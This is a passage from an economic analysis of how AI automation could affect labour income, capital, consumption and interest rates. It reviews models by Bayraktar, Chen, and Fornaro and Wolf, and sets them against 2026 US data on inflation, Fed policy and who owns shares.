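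The difference between paid work and work done matters more. In the adverse case, firms choose an index of 0.526. Paid work per low-skilled worker then falls by 81% and work done falls by 73%, so machines replace only about a tenth of the work these people stop doing. In the growth case, firms choose 0.427, and machines replace nearly half of it. In the task-based models described earlier, a machine that takes over a task also completes it. Here, most of the lost low-skilled work is not replaced, and the economy has to make up for it through higher productivity and more high-skilled work.

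In the model, an 81% fall in a low-skilled worker's paid work is only a reduction in the amount of work. The worker does not become unemployed or look for another job. The fall might look like unemployment in a real economy, but in the model it follows directly from the formula in the table and is not caused by a lack of customers.

### Finding the long-run state

The firm that automates compares the gain from a small increase in a with the cost. It stops when

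extra output + wages saved = extra cost of adoption

In making this choice, it takes the wage, the capital stock and the population's mix of skills as given. The automation rents are the money it saves by automating work, minus the cost of adoption. Domestic households receive 45% of these rents, divided in proportion to their wealth, and the rest goes to owners outside the household sector, such as foreign investors.

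To solve the model, the computer starts with trial values for the automation index and the return on capital. These determine how much capital firms want and what wage they pay. The computer then calculates how much a household would choose to consume at each combination of wealth and skill. These choices determine how quickly households gain or lose wealth, and therefore how many end up at each level of wealth in the long run.

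The supply of capital is the sum of all households' wealth. If households hold more capital than firms want, the computer tries a lower return, and if they hold less, it tries a higher one. Once supply matches demand, it checks whether the firm would gain by automating a little more or less, adjusts the index and starts again. The process ends in a stationary equilibrium, where households still move between rich and poor and between skill groups, but totals and prices stay constant.

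### What happens in each case

Both cases start from the same economy because the seven numbers have no effect until firms automate. The shares of high-skilled households and the labour shares below are calculated from the paper's functions and results.

| | No automation | Adverse case | Growth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation index | 0 | 0.526 | 0.427 |
| Capital | 2.540 | 2.036 | 4.144 |
| Capital, relative to no automation | 1 | 0.80 | 1.63 |
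| Consumption | 1.246 | 0.609 | 1.474 |
| Consumption, relative to no automation | 1 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
| Output | 1.399 | 1.088 | 2.011 |
| Output, relative to no automation | 1 | 0.78 | 1.44 |
| Pay of a low-skilled worker | 0.671 | 0.147 | 0.496 |
| Pay of a high-skilled worker | 1.119 | 1.586 | 2.115 |
| Share of households that are high-skilled | 50% | 31% | 35% |
| Labour share | 64% | 55% | 52% |
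| Return on capital after wear | 13.8% | 0.1% | 10.6% |

The labour share falls further in the growth case than in the adverse case, so an observer cannot tell from a falling labour share alone which case is under way. Total wages rise by 18% in the growth case because output grows by much more than labour's share of it shrinks.

The growth case still leaves some people worse off. Among low-skilled households with little wealth, average consumption drops by 17%, from 0.844 to 0.702. Their pay drops by 26%, and they own too little capital to benefit much from its growth. They can consume more than they earn because many are still spending what they saved during a period of high-skilled work. High-skilled households with equally little wealth consume 7% more than before.

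In the adverse case, even the households with the best jobs and the most wealth consume 31% less. High-skilled workers earn 42% more than before, but their pay falls by more than 90% when they become low-skilled. If one unit of time in the model is a year, as the 6% depreciation rate suggests, they can expect to become low-skilled after about 16 months and to stay low-skilled for about three years. They therefore save much of their pay while they are high-skilled, and those savings earn almost no return.

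### Why output falls in the adverse case

The production formula splits the change in output into the contributions of productivity, work and capital. The table gives them in log points, which add up exactly. For small changes, 0.01 log points is about 1%.

| Contribution to the change in output | Adverse case | Growth case |
|---|---|---|
| Higher productivity | +0.095 | +0.171 |
| Change in work done, with the old mix of skills | −0.043 | +0.136 |
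| Fewer high-skilled workers | −0.223 | −0.120 |
| Change in capital | −0.080 | +0.176 |
| Total | −0.251 | +0.363 |

In the adverse case, the drop in work done lowers output by about 0.27 log points. The loss of capital lowers it by another 0.08, and higher productivity raises it by only 0.09. Almost all of the drop in work comes from the shrinking number of high-skilled workers. If half of all households had remained high-skilled, the same technology would have reduced the work done only slightly, and the productivity gain would have more than made up for it.

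Consumption falls much further than output because the economy has to use more of what it produces for other purposes.

| Use of output | No automation | Adverse case | Growth case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | 1.246 | 0.609 | 1.474 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | 0.152 | 0.390 | 0.284 |
| Cost of adopting automation | 0 | 0.077 | 0.278 |
| Rents to owners outside the household sector | 0 | 0.013 | −0.025 |

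The fraction of capital that wears out each year rises from 6% to 19% in the adverse case. Bayraktar attributes this to equipment becoming obsolete when companies reorganise around AI. Although the capital stock is a fifth smaller, replacing what wears out takes more than twice as much output as before. The extra replacement accounts for over a third of the fall in consumption. Lower output accounts for about half, and the cost of adoption for most of the rest.

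Faster wear also explains the collapse in the return on capital. Before subtracting wear, capital earns 19.8% a year without automation and 19.2% in the adverse case, so it is almost as productive in the adverse case. But wear there offsets nearly the whole 19.2%.

Households still hold so much capital, even though it earns them almost nothing, because their pay has become far riskier. A high-skilled worker now earns almost 11 times as much as a low-skilled one, compared with 1.67 times before. According to the paper's formulas, if households had still demanded the old return of 13.8%, the capital stock would have fallen by about 65% at the same level of automation. Precautionary saving limits the fall to 20%.

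More saving would add almost nothing to long-run consumption in Bayraktar's adverse case, because an extra unit of capital produces barely enough to cover its own depreciation. In *Robots Are Us*, by contrast, a higher saving rate makes people better off.

### A cost that the firm does not pay

The firm's rule for choosing *a* leaves out the cost of wear. The households whose savings finance the capital own it, so they bear that cost.

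In the adverse case, a firm that starts automating from zero gains 0.589 per unit of a after the cost of adoption. The same change increases annual wear by 0.25 × 2.540, or 0.635 per unit, so a firm that had to pay for this damage would not begin to automate. The gain shrinks as automation increases and stays below the cost of wear at every level that Bayraktar reports.

The firm's motive for automating also differs between the two cases. At the start of the adverse case, a small rise in a lowers output, because machines make up for so little of the work that people stop doing. Output falls by 0.28 per unit of a, but the firm automates anyway because it saves 0.88 in wages. When it stops, at a = 0.526, a further small rise would increase output slightly, and saved wages would make up just over half of the gain. In the growth case, the whole gain at the stopping point comes from extra output,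 and further automation would slightly raise the wages the firm pays. These figures are calculations from the paper's formulas.

In the adverse case, even moderate automation does not leave households better off. Consumption falls to 0.916 at an automation index of 0.25, 0.636 at 0.50 and 0.269 at 0.90.

### If automation did not reduce skills

The adverse case assumes that automation makes it harder for people to move into high-skilled work and easier to fall out of it. Bayraktar stresses that this is not an established fact. He therefore solves the model again with other assumptions about mobility, keeping the automation index fixed. With neutral mobility, automation does not affect movement between the groups. With upward mobility, it helps people move into high-skilled work, for example because AI makes difficult jobs easier to learn.

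In both tests, capital and output end up higher than they would without automation, but consumption ends up lower. The paper's abstract reports that reversing the mobility assumption raises consumption substantially, but that increase is relative to the adverse case, where consumption has fallen by half, not to an economy that never automated.

The change in output follows from the production formula. At an index of 0.526, the work done is 66% of its old level with adverse mobility, 94% with neutral mobility and 121% with upward mobility. Even if the capital stock stayed at its old level of 2.54, output would be about 5% higher than without automation with neutral mobility and 24% higher with upward mobility.

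Consumption does not recover because capital still wears out three times as fast. Replacing worn-out capital would take 0.49 a year if the stock stayed at 2.54, and more if it grew. With the cost of adoption added, output would have to rise by at least 29% for households to consume as much as they originally did.

So a country's capital stock and GDP could grow, as in the growth case, while its households consumed less, as in the adverse case, a combination that neither main scenario describes. GDP includes spending on replacing capital, which makes it a poor guide to living standards, as in Lennox and Dixon's model of Australia. Faster obsolescence makes GDP even less reliable as a guide because more capital has to be replaced.

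Changing one assumption about mobility raises capital and output from below their old levels to above them. Evidence on whether workers displaced by AI move up or down would therefore help decide between the scenarios. For consumption, evidence on how quickly AI makes other equipment obsolete would be more useful.

### From "demand externality" to "adverse incidence"

In the May version of the paper, Bayraktar called the adverse case demand-base erosion and concluded that a demand externality leads firms to automate too much. In the July version, Bayraktar renamed it adverse incidence and dropped the claim that the outcome is inefficient. In economics, "incidence" means who ends up bearing a cost or receiving a gain.

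The new name fits the equations better. Low-skilled households with little wealth have a high marginal propensity to consume out of wealth, but this is not what reduces output. Firms can always sell what they make at the market price. If poor households spent less and saved more, the capital stock would be larger and output higher. In the slump described earlier, where the interest rate cannot fall, lower spending by the same households would reduce output.

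The change also affects how to read the paper's policy calculations. Bayraktar scores each level of automation by adding up household consumption and low-skilled workers' wages, with a chosen weight on each. In the adverse case, no automation scores highest. The May version presented this as the government's choice. In July, Bayraktar says the score reflects political priorities and does not measure efficiency. To prove that the market outcome is inefficient, the paper would have to compare it with what a government could achieve under the same limits on insurance and borrowing.

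Yet automation does seem wasteful in this calibration. Suppose that firms in the adverse case stopped automating overnight, low-skilled workers got their old tasks back, and capital wore out at the old rate again. The existing capital and mix of skills would then produce 1.21. After replacing worn-out capital, this would leave 1.09 for consumption, compared with 0.61 under automation. Households as a group could therefore consume far more even before the capital stock recovered. This rough calculation assumes that automation is easy to reverse, and it doesn't check that every household would gain. But it suggests that the waste comes from worn-out capital and lost work, whereas the May version attributed it to a lack of customers.

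The calculations do not support the July abstract's claim that broader ownership helps cause the growth case. Domestic households receive 45% of automation rents in both cases. In the growth case, those rents are slightly negative because adoption costs more than the wages it saves, so a larger share would slightly lower households' income at the same level of automation. Bayraktar examines ownership, taxes and rebates in separate experiments, and uses US data to place the current economy near the boundary between the two cases.

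### How far to trust the numbers

Bayraktar describes the adverse case as a stress test and doesn't present either case as an estimate. The wage ratio comes from data, and the capital share of 0.36 and the initial 6% rate of wear are conventional. But the values for lost tasks, obsolescence and mobility, which matter most here, are assumptions. Bayraktar also chose adoption costs that put the automation index in the adverse case close to one half. The model can show that a given combination of assumptions lowers consumption, but not how likely that combination is.

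The treatment of skill is hard to reconcile with the data behind the wage ratio. Without automation, a household changes skill group every two years on average, again taking one unit of time as a year, whereas people who earn degrees keep them. Frequent switching spreads the losses across households, because low-skilled households can expect to earn high pay again before long and high-skilled ones can expect their high pay to end. If skill lasted for most of a career, high-skilled workers would have more to gain from automation, and the losses would fall on the same people for decades.

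Households in the model also discount the future by 15% a year, far more than economists normally assume. At much lower rates, they save so much that their wealth reaches the maximum the computer program allows, and Bayraktar says the 15% figure is not an estimate of people's patience. At that rate, capital earns 13.8% a year after depreciation and is worth only 1.8 years of output, about half as much as in Korinek and colleagues' model of the United States. An economy with more capital would have more to lose from obsolescence, so a realistic discount rate would not necessarily make the adverse case milder.

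The program allows only 31 values for wealth, evenly spaced from 0 to 18. The paper defines low-wealth households as those with no more than 1.2, which covers just three of these values (0, 0.6 and 1.2). The fall in poor households' consumption from 0.844 to 0.702 is therefore based on a very coarse approximation of their wealth. The direction of the fall is more credible than its size, because these households depend mainly on their pay, which falls by a quarter. Bayraktar checks that supply equals demand to within a tiny error, but a model can pass that check even when its wealth values are widely spaced.

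The comparison also leaves out the transition between long-run states. In the growth case, households have to build additional capital worth more than a year of the economy's original output. They would probably have to consume less for a while, and a household near retirement might not live to see the benefit. In the adverse case, households could at first maintain their consumption by letting the capital stock run down. Because the model does not trace the transition, it cannot be used to assess either possibility or to estimate how long the gains or losses would take to appear.

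### A race between displacement and new tasks

Bayraktar's model contains no new occupations for displaced workers to enter. The speed at which new occupations appear is central to Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (March 2026). Chen's model also produces both good and bad outcomes from one set of equations, and the bad outcome is a spending shortfall.

Chen follows the labour share over time:

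change in labour share = new tasks − direct substitution by AI − feedback from weak sales

The feedback is the loop from Citrini's memo, in which weak sales lead firms to automate more. Chen assumes that households spend 85% of labour income and 15% of capital income.

The equation leads to three results. If new tasks appear faster than AI takes over old ones, the labour share holds steady or rises. If they appear more slowly, it declines but settles at a lower level. If AI's capabilities also improve faster than a threshold rate, the feedback dominates and the labour share collapses towards zero unless the government intervenes. The threshold is higher when new tasks appear faster.

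Suppose that direct substitution is proportional to the growth of AI capability and that most firms have adopted AI. With the model's parameters, when capability grows by 5% a year, substitution lowers the labour share by about 0.6 percentage points a year and new tasks raise it by about 0.5, so the two nearly cancel out. When capability grows by 20% a year, substitution lowers the labour share by 2.4 points a year and new tasks initially still add about 0.5, so the labour share falls by about two points a year, before counting any feedback from weak sales.

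Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameters. In the median run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but in about 14% of runs demand fell short by more than 30%. That percentage depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters, so it is not an estimate of the chance of a crisis.

The threshold for collapse is the weakest part of the paper. Chen's formula and parameters put it at about 45% annual capability growth, yet the paper calls a scenario with 40% growth explosive. In the proof's printed equation, faster substitution and stronger feedback both make the labour share more stable, which is the opposite of what Chen concludes.

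Household spending in the model follows fixed percentages, so people cannot save more in response to risk, whereas they do in Bayraktar's economy. The equation for the labour share also has no interest rate that could fall and encourage investment when sales are weak. Chen acknowledges that the 15% figure for capital income is below empirical estimates of 30% to 40%, and that a more realistic figure would weaken the feedback and raise the threshold further. Lower prices could also protect workers' purchasing power, especially where competition forces firms to pass on cost savings.

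## Whether interest rates can restore spending

In Fornaro and Wolf's model, AI automation causes a slump only if the central bank keeps the real interest rate at its pre-AI level. If the bank sets whatever rate keeps everyone employed, the same automation produces a boom. Much of the disagreement between pessimists and optimists is therefore about whether a central bank can move its rate far enough, and what the drawbacks would be.

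### A boom led by investment

The table shows Fornaro and Wolf's economy at full employment as J, the share of tasks that machines do, rises gradually from 0.40 to 0.43. They show these results only as charts, so the numbers are calculated from their equations and parameters. The natural rate, in the last column, is the real return on capital that keeps everyone employed.

| | Output | Workers' consumption | Capitalists' consumption | Investment | Inflation, relative to target | Natural rate |
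|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100.0 | 60.0 | 10.7 | 29.3 | 0 | 5.5% |
| Year 1 | 100.4 | 58.7 | 10.6 | 31.0 | +2.2 points | 6.6% |
| Year 3 | 101.5 | 58.2 | 10.7 | 32.6 | +0.1 points | 6.6% |
| Year 11 | 105.5 | 60.1 | 11.0 | 34.4 | −0.4 points | 5.7% |
| Long run | 110.0 | 62.7 | 11.3 | 36.0 | 0 | 4.7% |

By the third year, firms invest 11% more than before, while workers consume 3% less. Workers' consumption does not recover until the eleventh year.

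The central bank has to raise its rate at first because firms want to build more machines than capitalists are willing to finance at 5.5%, and the economy would otherwise overheat. The natural rate stays above its old level for about 13 years, then falls below it because the investment boom has faded and workers receive a smaller share of income. Fornaro and Wolf note that if expanding investment quickly is costly enough, the early rise disappears and the natural rate falls from the start.

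### Why prices rise first

In the first year J rises to 0.415, which cuts the labour share from 60% to 58.5%, but output rises by only 0.4%. Firms will keep everyone employed only if the real wage falls by 2.2%. Money wages in the model stay constant at full employment, so prices have to rise instead:

new price level / old price level = old real wage / new real wage = 60.0 / 58.7 = 1.022

This contradicts the common view that higher productivity lowers inflation. That view leaves out the displacement effect. Output would have to rise by about 2.6% for prices to stay level in the first year. Automation that replaces many workers but saves little money is therefore the most likely to cause inflation. Once firms have added more machines, real wages recover and inflation runs slightly below target.

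By the same equations, a central bank that held prices constant in the first year, rather than accepting the early inflation, would leave employment about 4% below its full level. Fornaro and Wolf warn that central banks may face an unusual combination of fast productivity growth, high inflation and a weak labour market. A rate cut would help the labour market but worsen inflation.

### When the rate would have to fall below zero

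The long-run natural rate of 4.7% is the return on machines. Savers accept a much lower return on government bonds, which are easier to sell. Fornaro and Wolf add this preference to the model and set the initial gap between the two returns at 5 percentage points, so bonds start with a real return of 0.5%. The bond rate consistent with full employment then rises to about 1.7% during the boom and eventually falls to about −0.4%.

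In the paper's simulation, the central bank cannot push the real bond rate below zero. The economy ends up in a liquidity trap, where spending is too low for full employment but the bank cannot cut rates further. The table gives the long-run results, again calculated from the paper's parameters.

| | Rate can fall as far as needed | Rate stops at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 110.0 | 102.2 |
| Capital stock | 240 | 219 |
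| Workers' total income | 62.7 | 58.3 |
| Employment, relative to full employment | 100% | 94% |

Output still ends up higher than before automation, unlike in the fixed-rate slump, but workers as a group earn 3% less than before. A rate only 0.4 points too high reduces output by 7%, through the same feedback as in that slump.

The trap also begins after only about ten years, even though the required bond rate would take more than 20 years to reach zero if there were no lower limit. Firms in the model foresee the weak sales and stop adding machines, which ends the boom early. Real companies cannot predict sales a decade ahead, so this timing is less credible than the long-run result.

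The simulation probably exaggerates the risk from an AI shock of this size. Central banks set nominal rates, but Fornaro and Wolf apply the limit to the real rate for simplicity. If people expect inflation of 2%, a nominal rate of zero means a real rate of −2%, well below the −0.4% that full employment requires. The economy would then avoid the trap unless weak demand had already lowered expected inflation or automation had cut the labour share by much more than three percentage points.

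### Making labour cheaper for employers

Fornaro and Wolf propose employment subsidies, or equivalently cuts in payroll taxes. With a subsidy, labour costs the firm less than the worker receives. Firms can then afford to keep everyone employed without a fall in the real wage, so prices need not rise as much. The subsidy also gives money to people who spend all of it.

The paper charts the subsidy's effects without stating its rate, but its equations imply the rate needed. In the first year of automation, a subsidy of about 2.2% of wages, costing about 1.3% of output, would keep prices and employment where they were. A constant subsidy lowers the price level only once, so as real wages fall a little further over the next two years, the subsidy would have to rise to about 3% to keep prices stable.

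In the liquidity trap, a permanent subsidy of about 0.9% of wages would restore full employment. Output would rise from 102.2 to 108.6, at a cost of about 0.6. The gain is so large relative to the subsidy because of the same feedback that makes the trap severe, so any doubt about the size of the slump also applies to the size of the gain.

The policy's effect also depends on how the government pays for the subsidy. In the model, it collects a fixed sum from capitalists, who save less but consume almost as much as before. If workers paid the tax instead, the policy would add little to demand. A tax on profits could discourage the investment that the boom requires.

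The subsidy has another drawback during the boom, when the economy has no idle workers. Workers consume more, so the central bank has to raise rates, and firms build fewer machines. In the trap, extra consumption instead encourages firms to invest. Fornaro and Wolf assume that the subsidy does not change which tasks firms automate. That is reasonable for subsidies this small, since a worker in the example would still cost about a fifth more than a machine.

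### The labour share and the natural rate since 1970

The prediction that a lower labour share eventually means lower interest rates has some support in US data. In the New York Fed's *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (2026), Sophia Cho and John Williams compare the labour share of nonfarm businesses with estimates of the natural rate, which economists write as R\*. Between 1970 and 2000, the labour share fluctuated between 60% and 65% and the natural rate between 2.5% and 4%. The labour share has since fallen to about 55% and the natural rate to about 1%.

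Many unrelated series drift downwards together, so Cho and Williams test whether the natural rate and the labour share have a stable long-run relationship. They find strong evidence of one, and it holds when they allow for a time trend or end the sample in 2005. On average, a natural rate one percentage point higher goes with a labour share about 2.5 points higher. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, the labour share falls by 3 points and the natural rate by 0.8 points, a broadly similar ratio of a little under 4 to 1.

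This does not establish that automation lowers the natural rate, because slower growth and longer lives may have reduced both the natural rate and the labour share. Cho and Williams suggest that faster trend growth could raise both. But AI might raise growth while reducing the labour share, in which case the natural rate could not be clearly predicted from the historical pattern. Rachel (2025) lists AI among the forces that could push the natural rate up, but concludes that several of them would probably have to act together to return it to its pre-2008 level.

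### What central banks saw in 2026

Before becoming chairman of the Federal Reserve in 2026, Kevin Warsh argued that AI could be a powerful disinflationary force (Schmedders, 2026, *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*). He reasoned that more efficient companies would let the economy grow without adding to inflation, so the Fed could lower rates. Fornaro and Wolf cite this argument as an example of reasoning that leaves out displacement.

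The Fed under Warsh has so far raised rates, making its first increase in three years in September 2026, to a range of 3.75% to 4%. Inflation was 3.8% in the year to August, according to the Federal Reserve's *Minutes of the Federal Open Market Committee* (2026). Fed staff attributed the increase over the previous year mostly to tariffs, energy and input costs, and higher prices for technology goods linked to the AI build-out. Rugaber (2026) reports in *Fed minutes* that by the October meeting nearly all officials expected another rate increase in December.

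Levin (2026), in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed*, calls Warsh's argument a long-run bet, made while AI is adding to inflation. AI could raise inflation now and lower it later, as in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation. But other mechanisms produce the same order. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in the BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*, describe data-centre investment pushing up equipment prices and rising share prices encouraging households to spend. These pressures come from strong demand and can arise without AI displacing workers.

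The next table compares the two phases of the full-employment simulation with US data. The US investment and consumption figures come from Warsh's August speech *In Our Time* (2026), and the other US figures come from the Federal Reserve's September minutes.

| | Early phase of the model | Later phase of the model | United States, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business investment | Rises quickly | Levels off | Equipment and intangibles up about 9% in a year |
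| Inflation | Above target | At or slightly below target | 3.8%, with a target of 2% |
| Real wages | Fall | Rise above their old level | Hourly pay up 3.1%, less than prices |
| Real interest rates | Rise | Fall below their old level | Rising on longer-term bonds |
| Total consumption | Falls | Rises above its old level | Up more than 2% in a year, after inflation |
| Employment | Full | Full, if rates can fall enough | Unemployment of 4.1% |

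The US economy resembles the early phase in every row except consumption. In the model, a drop of up to 3% in workers' consumption funds the new machines, but American households were consuming more while companies also invested more. Borrowing from abroad, rising wealth and growth unrelated to AI could all explain the difference. The fall in real wages is weak evidence of displacement, since tariffs and expensive energy would also make prices rise faster than pay.

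The 2026 data are evidence against a spending shortfall that year. The Fed's rate was close to zero after inflation, unemployment was low, and inflation was well above target. In a slump like Fornaro and Wolf's, the actual rate is above the natural rate, but in 2026 it appears to have been below. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, some market commentators attributed part of the rise in Treasury yields to heavy borrowing by AI companies. An investment boom would raise the natural rate through this kind of borrowing.

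A high natural rate during the build-out may not last. Fornaro and Wolf's model predicts a later fall, but the rate could stay high if AI keeps speeding up innovation, as Warsh hoped in a November speech reported by AP (2026). Warsh also described the risk that disappointing returns on AI investment would cause a steep drop in the stock market, which would reduce spending for reasons unrelated to the labour share. These outcomes look alike while companies are still increasing their investment. Once investment levelled off, it would become clear whether the economy needed lower rates than before the boom to stay at full employment.

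Aldasoro and colleagues warn that central banks will keep rates too low if they mistake an investment boom for a lasting rise in productive capacity, and too high if they underestimate the new capacity. Keeping rates too high could turn the boom that Fornaro and Wolf describe into a slump. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest changing rates gradually as evidence arrives.

The Fed would have room to respond to a moderate slump. If the real natural rate is about 1%, as in the estimates Cho and Williams use, and automation lowered it by 0.9 points, as in the bond version of the model, it would fall to about 0.1%. With expected inflation of 2%, full employment would then require a nominal rate of about 2%. An ordinary recession at the same time could require the Fed to cut the rate the rest of the way to zero.

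Rate changes also affect some kinds of spending much more than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Anyone forecasting 2027 is forecasting data centers’*, describes the Fed as preparing to raise rates during an AI boom that it cannot cool. Rugaber reports that home sales have fallen sharply with mortgage rates above 7%. If AI investment responds as little to lower rates as to higher ones, a central bank fighting an AI slump would have to rely on households borrowing for homes and other purchases, including households whose wages AI had reduced.

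## Who receives the gains and how much they spend

A central bank has a smaller shortfall in demand to fill if the owners of AI spend most of the income that workers lose. Whether they would depends on who owns the companies that profit from automation and how much those households spend as they get richer.

### Who owns American shares

In the first quarter of 2026, the richest tenth of American households held about 87% of the shares and mutual funds that households own outside retirement accounts. Households between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth held 11.6%, and the bottom half held 1.1%. The last two figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, and the first is the remainder.

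The middle group's ownership share rose from 17% in 1989 to 21% in 2002, then fell to 11% by 2019 and has barely changed since. Meanwhile, the holdings of households between the 90th and 99th percentiles grew from $18.9 trillion to $24.0 trillion in the year to mid-2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

Other kinds of wealth are spread a little more widely than shares. The top 1% own about half of all shares, but *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (Beren, 2026) puts their portion of total household wealth at 32.5%, a record, and the bottom half's at 2.3%.

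These figures somewhat overstate the concentration because they leave out retirement accounts, through which many workers own shares. They are also partly projections, because a detailed survey of household finances takes place only every three years, and statisticians interpolate between surveys and forecast beyond the latest one (Federal Reserve, *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview*). But no plausible correction would make the typical worker a large shareholder. Only 19.0% of families owned any shares directly in 2025 (Beren 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*).

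### Spending out of income and out of wealth

A household's MPC out of wealth, the extra amount it spends each year when its assets gain a dollar in value, is normally much smaller than its MPC out of income. A household that wants its wealth to last can spend only a little of it each year.

Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, a Federal Reserve staff note, estimate both from decades of quarterly US data.

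| Source of the extra dollar | Households | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| Income other than government transfers | All | 65 cents |
| Wealth of any kind, before 2012 | All | 3.3 cents |
| Wealth of any kind, since 2012 | All | 2.7 cents |
| Wealth of any kind | Top fifth by income | 0.8 cents |
| Wealth of any kind | Other four fifths | 7.5 cents |
| Housing | All | About 5 cents |
| Shares | All | About 1 cent |

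The average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) out of wealth fell because a growing share of wealth went to people who spend little of it. Beach and colleagues find that this decline explains most of the weakness in US consumer spending between 2012 and 2019, when spending was about 4.5% lower than its earlier relationship with income and wealth implied.

*Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, a Boston Fed study that followed American families from 1999 to 2013, found that wealthier households also have a lower MPC out of income, meaning they change their spending less when their income changes.

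A lost wage can't be compared directly with a capital gain, because a wage is a yearly flow and a share price is a stock of wealth. Suppose automation permanently moves $1 a year from wages to profits, and investors value companies at 20 times their annual profit. Workers lose $1 of income every year, while shareholders gain $20 of wealth once. If workers cut their spending by 65 cents a year, whether shareholders' extra spending makes up for it depends on which estimate of the wealth MPC is right.

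| MPC out of share wealth | Owners' extra spending per year | Workers' lost spending per year | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cent | $0.20 | $0.65 | −$0.45 |
| 1.6 cents | $0.33 | $0.65 | −$0.32 |
| 5.0 cents | $1.00 | $0.65 | +$0.35 |

The 1.0 cent estimate for shares comes from Beach and colleagues. Bayraktar gets 1.6 cents by combining their figures for the two income groups with data on who owns shares. In *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*, Ma (2025) reports that the response to share prices has risen to 5 cents from below 2 cents in 2010, while Beach and colleagues find that the response to wealth as a whole has weakened.

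The table is only a rough guide. Low-paid workers with no savings probably cut their spending by more than 65 cents for each dollar of pay they lose. The 65-cent estimate covers dividends and interest as well as pay, so profits that companies pay out may raise owners' spending by more than the table shows.

Even a small MPC can matter when share prices rise by trillions of dollars. Econbrowser's *How Much Is the Stock Market Boom Fueling Consumption?* cites a calculation by two Banque de France economists, based on estimates by Beach and colleagues. It attributes about half of US consumption in 2025 (presumably meaning consumption growth) to the stock market. This may help explain why American households kept increasing their consumption during the investment boom, unlike the workers in Fornaro and Wolf's simulation. The spending could therefore stop if share prices fell.

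Fornaro and Wolf assume that capitalists spend about 1 cent more for each extra dollar of wealth, which is close to the lower estimates. In their slump, automation initially leaves 0.7% of output unsold. By their equations, that initial gap would shrink to less than 0.1% if capitalists spent 5 cents instead. The slump would be no milder if the interest rate never moved. Output would still end up 7% lower, because capitalists would also cut back more sharply as sales fell and their wealth shrank. But the slump would be much easier to prevent, since a permanent increase in spending of less than 0.1% of output would be enough.

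### How much of consumption comes from high earners

Bloomberg's *Top 10% of Earners Drive a Growing Share of US Consumer Spending* (2025) reported an estimate by Mark Zandi of Moody's Analytics that the top tenth of US earners accounted for 49.2% of consumer spending in mid-2025, the highest share since at least 1989. Other measures are far lower. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026) compares several of them, and *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility* (Hoham and Yang) adds one for the top fifth.

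| Measure | Group | Latest share of consumption | Earlier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's Analytics | Top 10% | 49.2% (mid-2025) | Lower in every quarter since 1989 |
| Consumer Expenditure Surveys | Top 10% | 22.9% (2024) | 23.5% (2014) |
| Government prototype | Top 10% | 25.7% (2023) | 26.3% (2000) |
| Hoham and Yang | Top 20% | 57% (2020 to mid-2025) | 53% (1990s) |

Moody's estimates each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its estimated income, so any error in the saving estimate carries over. The government asks households what they buy, but its surveys miss many of the richest. Hoham and Yang point out that the top fifth receives about 47% of income in the spending survey, compared with 60% in the Federal Reserve's survey of household finances, which covers the wealthy better. Zandi told Advisor Perspectives (2026) that the trend in the Moody's figures is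 more reliable than their level.

The top tenth's share of spending therefore probably lies between a quarter and a half. But none of these measures can establish whether owners would replace workers' spending, because they describe average spending, not how much owners would spend out of additional income. They also sort people by income, and many high earners live on salaries. If AI displaced well-paid office staff, as in Citrini's memo, a high share for the top tenth would make the loss of spending larger. The same households would spend more if AI enriched shareholders and left those salaries alone.

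Hoham and Yang simulate a version of this contrast in two economies, one based on household data from 1998 and the other on data from 2022. They apply a rise in unemployment from 4% to 6% and, separately, a drop in the return on assets from 4% to zero. In the more unequal 2022 economy, the job losses reduce total consumption slightly less and the drop in returns reduces it slightly more. The shocks last only a year, so the simulation is better evidence about recessions than about a permanent shift from wages to profits.

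### Why ownership hardly matters in Bayraktar's model

In both of Bayraktar's main cases, domestic households receive 45% of automation rents, so broader ownership cannot explain why one case turns out better. A separate experiment varies that share in the adverse case. Throughout the model, lower consumption occurs at full employment and without a spending shortfall.

| Households' share of automation rents | Capital | Consumption | Households' return on wealth |
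|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.993 | 0.602 | 0.45% |
| 0.15 | 2.007 | 0.604 | 0.50% |
| 0.45 | 2.036 | 0.609 | 0.60% |
| 0.60 | 2.050 | 0.611 | 0.65% |

Raising the share from zero to 0.60 increases consumption by only 0.009, while automation has cut it by about 0.64. The gain is small because the rents, as implied by the returns in the table, are only about 0.023, or 2% of output. Even if households received all of them, they would recover less than 4% of the lost consumption.

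This experiment does not redistribute most of the income from capital, because households already own the entire capital stock and receive its ordinary return whatever their share of the rents. In the adverse case, capital wears out so fast that this return is close to zero, and sharing it differently would not restore it.

The experiment moves rents from outsiders to domestic households, which divide them in proportion to their wealth. A household with no savings receives nothing, however large the domestic share is, so the experiment also doesn't test broad ownership. Testing that would require giving poor households a stake they had not bought, such as a share in the national fund that Imas proposes.

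The model also has no stock market. A unit of capital always costs one unit of output, so news about AI cannot make owners suddenly richer, and the evidence on spending out of share gains has no direct counterpart in the model. The model's MPCs out of wealth are much higher than the US estimates. Poor low-skilled households spend 28 cents of an extra dollar of wealth and rich high-skilled ones spend 14 cents, compared with 7.5 and 0.8 cents in Beach and colleagues' estimates. Moving a dollar of wealth from a rich household to a poor one would raise spending by about 14 cents in the model, but by only about 7 cents on the US estimates.

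### Taxing automation

Bayraktar's tax experiments affect consumption much more than the ownership experiment does. Firms pay a fixed tax per unit of the automation index, 15% of the revenue is lost to administrative costs, and households share the rest equally. The results for the adverse case are as follows:

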